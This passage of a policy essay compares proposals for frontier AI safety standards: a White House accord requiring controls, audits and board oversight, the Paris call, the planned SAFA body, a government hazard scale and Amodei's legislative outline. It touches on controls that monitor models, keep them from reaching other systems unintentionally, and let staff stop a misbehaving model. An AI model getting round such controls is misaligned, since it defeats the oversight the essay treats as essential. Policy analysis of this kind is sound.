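The text, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length, asks each company for four layers of control:

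1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, and keep them from getting into other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

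This would be a real improvement at companies such as xAI and Meta, whose governance the Future of Life Institute graded poorly.

For two months it had no public timetable. On 3 December, administration officials met the companies, which by then included SpaceX in place of xAI, and the White House announced some dates, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company should have formed its internal team, hired an external auditor and announced a process for putting the controls in place. The companies committed to having "minimum internal standards for internal controls" by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" for a board committee to have met to review compliance by then.

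Measured against the five parts of a working standard, those minimum standards are still mostly blank:

| Part | What the companies have agreed | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| **Agreed measure** | A list of topics, including cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and unintended access | A common way to measure any of them |
| **Pass mark or required control** | Minimum internal standards by 31 January | A published minimum |
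| **Method of checking** | Internal and external reviews of whether controls operate "as intended" | A common test method, and rules on what auditors may see |
| **Independent checker** | An external auditor or evaluator for each company | Required qualifications and a shared definition of independence |
| **Consequence for failing** | Reports to the board committee, which should see that the company fixes problems | Any penalty |

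The word "internal" in "minimum internal standards" suggests a separate minimum for each of the six companies, though the phrase could also mean one minimum for all of them. With separate minimums, one lab could require staff to stop a misbehaving model within 15 minutes, another could allow a day, and an auditor could find both sets of controls "operating as intended". A single published minimum, even a low one, would be much closer to a technical standard.

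The companies are due to hire their auditors a month before the deadline for the standards, so the contracts may not specify what the auditors will check. A board committee that meets on the last permitted day will review compliance with rules that have only just taken effect. An early meeting might still help decide what the first audit should cover.

The Accord imposes no penalty if a company misses a date. President Trump said AI companies should police themselves (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A company that lied publicly about its compliance could face action from the Federal Trade Commission, but one that admitted it was late would probably face only criticism. The Accord does acknowledge that it may make sense to turn these steps into law. A federal task force that Trump announced on 4 October is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities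 within 120 days (Crowell & Moring, 2026, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*). Its report should therefore arrive just after the January deadline.

### The Paris call and the Dumfries House Principles

Six governments signed the Paris call for AI safety and security of 9 November 2026: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed, according to NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı* (2026), including OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face. SaferAI signed too. Only OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the Paris call and the Accord. The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris call, BetaKit reported.

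The Paris call's promises come closer than the Accord's to the missing measure. The signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating models and to publish non-sensitive results in standard formats in a shared public repository, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). If the repository appears, outsiders could compare some results across labs. Developers also promised to provide ways to shut down their models and access for qualified independent experts. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who is responsible for large-scale harm. The Accord includes dates, but the French presidency's announcement of the Paris call gave no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

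The Dumfries House Principles, published on 4 December, are even more general. They grew out of a meeting that King Charles III held in Scotland in September, followed by confidential discussions among companies, officials and academics. The ten principles include requirements that AI be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and that people always remain in control, according to WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). Google DeepMind, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Anthropic sent representatives to the launch.

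IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) explains that the principles aim to describe values and limits against which people can judge their choices, rather than prescribe a regulatory system. John Lazar, president of Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed them and said it was now up to engineers to put them into practice. For Lazar, that means deciding who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, testing and monitoring the system as it changes, and being able to intervene when something goes wrong.

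## Why are the standards missing, and who could write them?

The standards are missing for two main reasons. Researchers can't yet measure some of the dangers well enough to set a pass mark, and nobody with authority over the labs has insisted on rules for the dangers researchers can measure. Slow procedures, rivalry between companies and competition law have also contributed.

### Slow procedures and hidden information

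ISO expects a standard to take about three years from proposal to publication. National bodies normally vote twice, for 12 weeks on a full draft and eight weeks on the final text. Those votes alone take 140 days, longer than the gap between major AI models, which was estimated in 2024 at about 110 days. The first harmonised European standard under the AI Act took 41 months from the Commission's request. At one major model every 110 days, a lab would have released about 11 in that time.

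That delay would make a test of hacking skill useless, but a rule on who may copy the weights would still work. Other bodies can also write such a rule without waiting for ISO. The SL5 Task Force, for example, published its detailed security draft a year after it was set up. Slow procedures are therefore a good explanation for why ISO has no pass mark for hacking skill, but they don't adequately explain why there is no common incident form.

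Standard-writers also need information that the labs hold, which may be getting harder to obtain and interpret. In AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Nat Purser of the auditing institute AVERI says that oversight becomes harder as models become more powerful, because their behaviour is harder to explain.

A law could force labs to share what they know, but it wouldn't fill the gaps in their knowledge. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify". If the developer can't verify a model's behaviour, an outside committee with the same records probably can't either. This is the best excuse for the missing measures, but it doesn't justify labs' secrecy about the results they already have.

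### Disagreement and the fear of losing a race

Rival labs set different danger thresholds and report their tests differently. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) cites a review of labs' reports on chemical and biological testing, which found that none met a common set of reporting criteria.

Some companies disagree about whether to have common standards. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks for harmonised rules on transparency and accountability, and for public bodies that can evaluate models before release. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects industry-wide coordination and wants each company to take responsibility for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). NVIDIA's Jensen Huang says predictions that AI could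 destroy humanity are "not grounded on science". NVIDIA sells AI chips, so a slowdown in AI development could reduce its sales.

A government could settle such a dispute, but the US administration doesn't want to. President Trump has argued that strict rules could slow American progress and help China close the gap, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). In China, Trump said that the United States opposes "anything to control" AI, Kornbluh reports. Yet his administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June. Fear of losing the race seems to have made the administration more reluctant to publish binding rules than to intervene.

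Congress could act without the president's agreement only with a very large majority. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* explains that a bill normally needs 60 votes to pass the Senate, and that overriding a veto takes 67 votes there and 290 in the House. From January, Democrats will have at least 56 seats in the Senate and 259 in the House, according to Lau and colleagues. If every Democrat voted for a safety bill, it would need four Republican senators to pass the Senate, but 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives to survive a veto.

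Wiblin thinks narrower measures, such as whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reports, could attract that much support. Congress could also attach AI provisions to bills that have to pass for other reasons. Wiblin reports that four in five Americans want safety rules even if they slow development, so public opinion isn't the obstacle.

### Would common standards break competition law?

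US antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). If competitors agree to hold back better models, customers may pay the same price for a worse product.

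Under antitrust law, an agreement on how to test a model is much easier to defend than one on when to release it. American courts usually weigh the benefits of a technical standard against any harm to competition. A 2004 law also limits the damages that a standards organisation may have to pay if it notifies the government of its work. But the organisation must be open and balanced, so a body that three labs ran for themselves might not qualify, and the law doesn't protect member companies.

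A Supreme Court case from 1988 shows how standard-setting can go wrong. Makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, feared that a widely used American safety code would approve plastic tubing. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against the change, which failed by 394 votes to 390. The court held that antitrust law applied to this conduct even though many governments routinely adopted the code.

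Before the subscribers sued, Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about such a waiver in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

For technical standards, guidance seems better than an exemption, which might protect agreements that have little to do with safety. Guidance could confirm that labs may discuss test methods, security controls and incident reports, and warn them not to discuss prices, customers or release dates. Joint limits on the speed of development are harder. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging"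 and need government support.

But antitrust law can't explain most of the gap. The Frontier Model Forum's members have discussed testing since 2023, and three of the largest labs openly planned a joint standards body in the same month as the lawsuit.

### Hassabis's proposal and the SAFA plan

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US standards body for frontier AI. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* reports that it could be a public-private partnership or an industry self-regulator, and that the federal government would oversee it either way. The body would write tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and work with federal agencies and national laboratories on those that affect national security.

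A set of benchmarks would determine which models counted as frontier models, so most start-ups and universities would be exempt. Labs would give the body access to each new frontier model 30 days before release. They would also publish technical details, vet key staff and fund safety research. These steps would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before a company could offer it in the United States.

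Hassabis wanted industry to provide most of the body's money, because it would need expensive experts and a lot of computing power, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The proposal covers all five parts of a working standard, at least in outline. The penalty for failing, exclusion from the American market, depends on the government.

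The later plan left the government out. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies were going ahead on their own and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. They provisionally called the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). A detailed summary by 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, lists four planned functions:

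- support outside testing of models before release
- write rules for reporting safety and security incidents
- define how labs should carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made
- certify independent auditors and audit organisations.

The working group hadn't decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. Some members thought CAISI lacked the resources for increasingly complex tests and wanted to add their own, but it was unclear how the two bodies would divide the work.

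Membership was also unsettled. The sponsors didn't expect the first assessments to cover Meta or many developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. SAFA could include them later if their models reached thresholds it set. That would give three companies a large say over when their competitors had to be tested.

Possible leaders included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano. Both are well qualified but could have conflicts of interest, because METR could seek certification from SAFA and Christiano sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation.

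Reports give different reasons for why the federal role disappeared, and both could be true. Stan (2026) writes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that a draft White House order failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李 reports that the effort stalled after Zuckerberg and Huang publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before it got more involved.

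SAFA was apparently still a plan in early December 2026. A news aggregator carried a claim that it had launched in October, but the three companies don't appear to have announced a launch, a chief executive or a first standard. Even if SAFA launches successfully, it might change little. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum warned that companies and policymakers sometimes create new organisations in response to public concern without solving the problem.

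### What FINRA has that SAFA would lack

Stan reports that the labs modelled SAFA on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit body that regulates more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. By law, almost every firm that trades securities for the public must join. FINRA writes rules, registers brokers, inspects firms, and can fine or expel those that break the rules. The firms pay for this through fees.

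The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA. It publishes most of FINRA's proposed rules for comment and decides whether to approve them. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. The SEC can also inspect FINRA, change its rules and remove its officers.

Without a supervisor of this kind, SAFA would have much less power over its members. A brokerage that FINRA expels loses the right to do most of its business, but a lab that left SAFA could keep selling its models. SAFA would also depend heavily on each sponsor. If three labs shared the costs equally and one left in protest at a strict rule, SAFA would lose a third of its income, whereas an average FINRA member provides about 0.03% of FINRA's.

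A supervisor could also have reduced the antitrust risk. In 1975 the Supreme Court ruled that antitrust law didn't apply to the New York Stock Exchange's fixed commissions because the SEC had the power to supervise them. Three labs that agree on rules without such oversight can't rely on that protection.

FINRA's record is mixed, even though the SEC oversees it. After the financier Allen Stanford's $7 billion fraud was exposed in 2009, a committee of FINRA's board found that at least five sources had given FINRA or its predecessor credible warnings between 2003 and 2005. Inspectors also regularly visited Bernard Madoff's brokerage but missed his much larger fraud, which he ran through an investment advisory business outside FINRA's authority. An AI standards body that covered only released models could similarly miss a dangerous model that a company had not released.

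Penalties haven't kept all repeat offenders out of the industry either. Egan, Matvos and Seru, in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), found that 7% of American financial advisers had records of misconduct, and that these advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

The SEC missed Madoff's fraud too, despite detailed warnings, so government supervision doesn't guarantee that misconduct is caught. But it gives the public someone else to complain to and a legal way to overrule the industry. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled preliminarily that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm before the SEC could review the decision. A private body that wanted to keep an AI model off the market might need similar government review.

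### A government hazard scale

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a November policy paper with no named author, proposes that the government write the standards. NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would jointly define levels of AI hazard and the safeguards for each. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test them against real incidents and publish them within six months.

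The paper follows the example of biosafety levels and the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities. Officials categorise a nuclear facility largely by how much of each radioactive material it holds, which an inspector can measure. The comparison is imperfect because nobody can yet measure with similar confidence how much an AI model could help a terrorist. In six months, the agencies could probably agree on provisional levels and firm security controls, but not on reliable tests for every danger.

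Federal examiners would work permanently inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, as they do at large banks and nuclear plants. They would have full access to facilities and models, and would check during development whether the safeguards matched the hazard level. Their authority would cover national security but not business decisions or what a chatbot may say.

Resident examiners would be a large improvement on three weeks of testing before a release, but the government would have to pay enough to recruit them. Ten examiners at each of five labs, at $400,000 a year each including overheads, would cost:

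5 × 10 × $400,000 = $20 million a year

That is twice CAISI's budget, but very little compared with what the labs spend. Examiners who spend years in one company may also come to share its point of view. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits that risk by rotating its resident inspectors between plants, and an AI regulator could do the same.

The proposal is weakest on penalties. The only ones it details are for AI used in high-risk military and intelligence missions, where companies could face civil liability if they knowingly concealed serious risks or recklessly ignored warnings. It doesn't specify what happens when an examiner finds that an ordinary commercial model lacks the required safeguards.

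Other groups want the government to have the final say too. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies asked for binding standards set by government, "not AI companies". Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that senators were meanwhile considering a duty of care that would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Such a duty would be quicker to enact than a hazard scale, but officials would still have to decide which steps were reasonable.

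### Amodei's legislative proposal

On 30 November 2026, Amodei outlined five elements for a federal law:

1. **Risk assessment.** Labs would assess risks before training a model or using it internally, as well as before release.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Independent evaluators would have almost the same access as employees.
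4. **A speed limit.** A lab would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.
5. **Pacing.** If a model's abilities passed certain limits without matching improvements in safeguards, the authorities could stop its training or use.

An authority could extend the waiting period considerably, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they follow the new rules.

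This goes much further than the draft bill that Anthropic had shared with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the bill would let the government block a model only if the model could foreseeably cause harm soon on the scale that California's SB 53 calls catastrophic, meaning more than 50 people dead or badly hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge, and no other federal agency could suspend the model.

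The two documents also differ on state laws. The draft bill would override some state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. In the November essay, Amodei argues that a federal law should set a minimum and let states go further in most areas. Anthropic would need to change the bill substantially to match the essay.

The outline still leaves out the technical content, calling for limits on dangerous abilities without proposing any figures. thezvi supports mandatory risk assessments but asks who would decide whether they were good enough, and doubts that anyone could write a reporting requirement that a reluctant lab couldn't game. Others object that the approach is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI.

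### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture means that an industry, or its biggest companies, shapes the rules to suit itself. Expensive rules can protect large companies, which can spread the cost over more sales. A $600,000 outside audit, for example, would cost 0.12% of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, but 6% for a company with $10 million.

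The people who make this charge don't all want the same thing. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails, but asks who writes them and whose interests they protect.

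Amodei's main reply is that the rules would cover only the largest developers. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's June framework would apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A start-up that earns $10 million would normally not have to pay for the audit. The waiting period would also restrict the leading lab most, because its newest model is the most likely to be much more capable than earlier models.

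Those are good replies to the claim that the whole plan is a trick to hurt small competitors, but they don't justify letting Anthropic write the details. The narrow blocking power in its draft bill is the kind of provision a large lab might want and few readers would notice. Companies that oppose regulation can influence the government too. If 李's account is right, Meta and NVIDIA helped to stop federal oversight before it began.

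李 reports fears that SAFA could become a barrier to entry for open-weight developers and that they would struggle to take part in writing its standards. Some requirements also don't suit their products, because a company that has published a model's weights can't monitor every user, add a filter to every copy or switch the model off.

Exempting open-weight models would be a mistake, though, because developers can't recall them after discovering a danger. A fairer standard would focus on what developers can do before publication, such as testing the model with its safeguards removed, since users can remove them too. The tests should apply to any sufficiently dangerous model. If the law used only revenue and spending to decide who must meet the standard, a small company could publish a dangerous model without meeting it. Public funding would keep the cost of the tests from ruining small developers.

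### Comparing the possible authors

States could also write standards. California's expert panel wants the state to license auditors and consider assigning them to labs instead of letting labs choose, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). At a California Senate hearing in October, a METR employee acknowledged that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with labs so that the labs keep working with them. Assigning auditors would reduce that pressure more than a promise of independence would.

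The table compares the main candidates. Its ratings are judgements based on their records and plans.

| Author | Expertise | Speed | Independence from labs | Power to enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ISO and the European standards bodies** | Strong on process, weaker on frontier models | Usually years | Fairly good, because national bodies vote | None of their own, but laws can rely on their standards |
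| **NIST and CAISI** | Strong, with few staff | Months for a draft | Good, but exposed to political pressure | None |
| **SAFA** | Probably the strongest | Potentially months | Weak | Undefined |
| **A new federal regulator** | Would have to recruit or borrow staff | Slow to create, then potentially fast | Good if it has its own funding and rotates staff | Potentially strong |
| **California and other states** | Would rely heavily on outsiders | Potentially months after a law passes | Fairly good | Fines and control over access to a large market |

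No candidate is well suited to every part of the work, which favours dividing it. Labs and CAISI could draft the test methods, because they have the most recent experience with frontier models. A public authority should set the pass mark and the penalties, because people who never agreed to the risk would bear much of the harm. The authority could revise the tests every few months without asking legislators to vote each time.

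This arrangement needs some protection against capture. The authority should publish drafts, disclose who proposed each change, and give smaller developers and independent researchers a vote on the test methods. It also needs enough staff to assess the labs' drafts and reject them if necessary, since an agency that can't understand a proposal will probably approve it.

### Why the United States and China both matter

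National standards have limited reach because people can use a model outside the country where it was built. On 22 September 2026, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI, according to Stan. The next day, Altman asked the UN Security Council for national and international standards.

The United States and China matter most because their companies develop most of the leading models, and American companies also design most of the chips. An agreement without either government would leave out most of the labs it needed to cover. Neither government joined the Paris call in November, although some American companies signed it.

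The two governments disagree about who should be in charge. Hassabis wants an American body to lead and hopes other countries will later agree on shared standards. China has called for a global organisation open to every country. ITPro questions why foreign companies would submit to American approval. The only incentive Hassabis proposes is access to the American market, which could influence a company that wants American customers but would have little effect on a Chinese lab that publishes its weights for anyone to download.

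Aviation offers a partial model. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, writes safety standards but can't ground an airline, so national authorities enforce them. The US aviation regulator checks whether other countries supervise their airlines properly, and if a country fails, its airlines can't add new services to the United States. An international AI body could likewise write the tests and leave enforcement to governments that control valuable markets and chips.

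AI would be harder to check than aircraft, because a government can see a foreign plane land but may not know that a secret model exists. The United States and China would also have to let outsiders verify their claims without revealing military or commercial secrets. Those problems could take years to solve, so a first agreement might be narrower. The two countries have already taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. To use it well, they would need to agree on what counts as a serious incident and how soon to report it.

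Some American officials fear that the United States would lose its lead if it adopted safety rules and China didn't. Amodei replies that stricter controls on chips, remote access to data centres and model theft would protect the lead and leave more time for safety work. The AI Futures Project estimates that the proposed waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, while IAPS put the American lead at seven to eight months. If those uncertain figures are right, the United States could adopt the waiting period alone and probably stay ahead, but it couldn't repeat such delays indefinitely unless China slowed down too.
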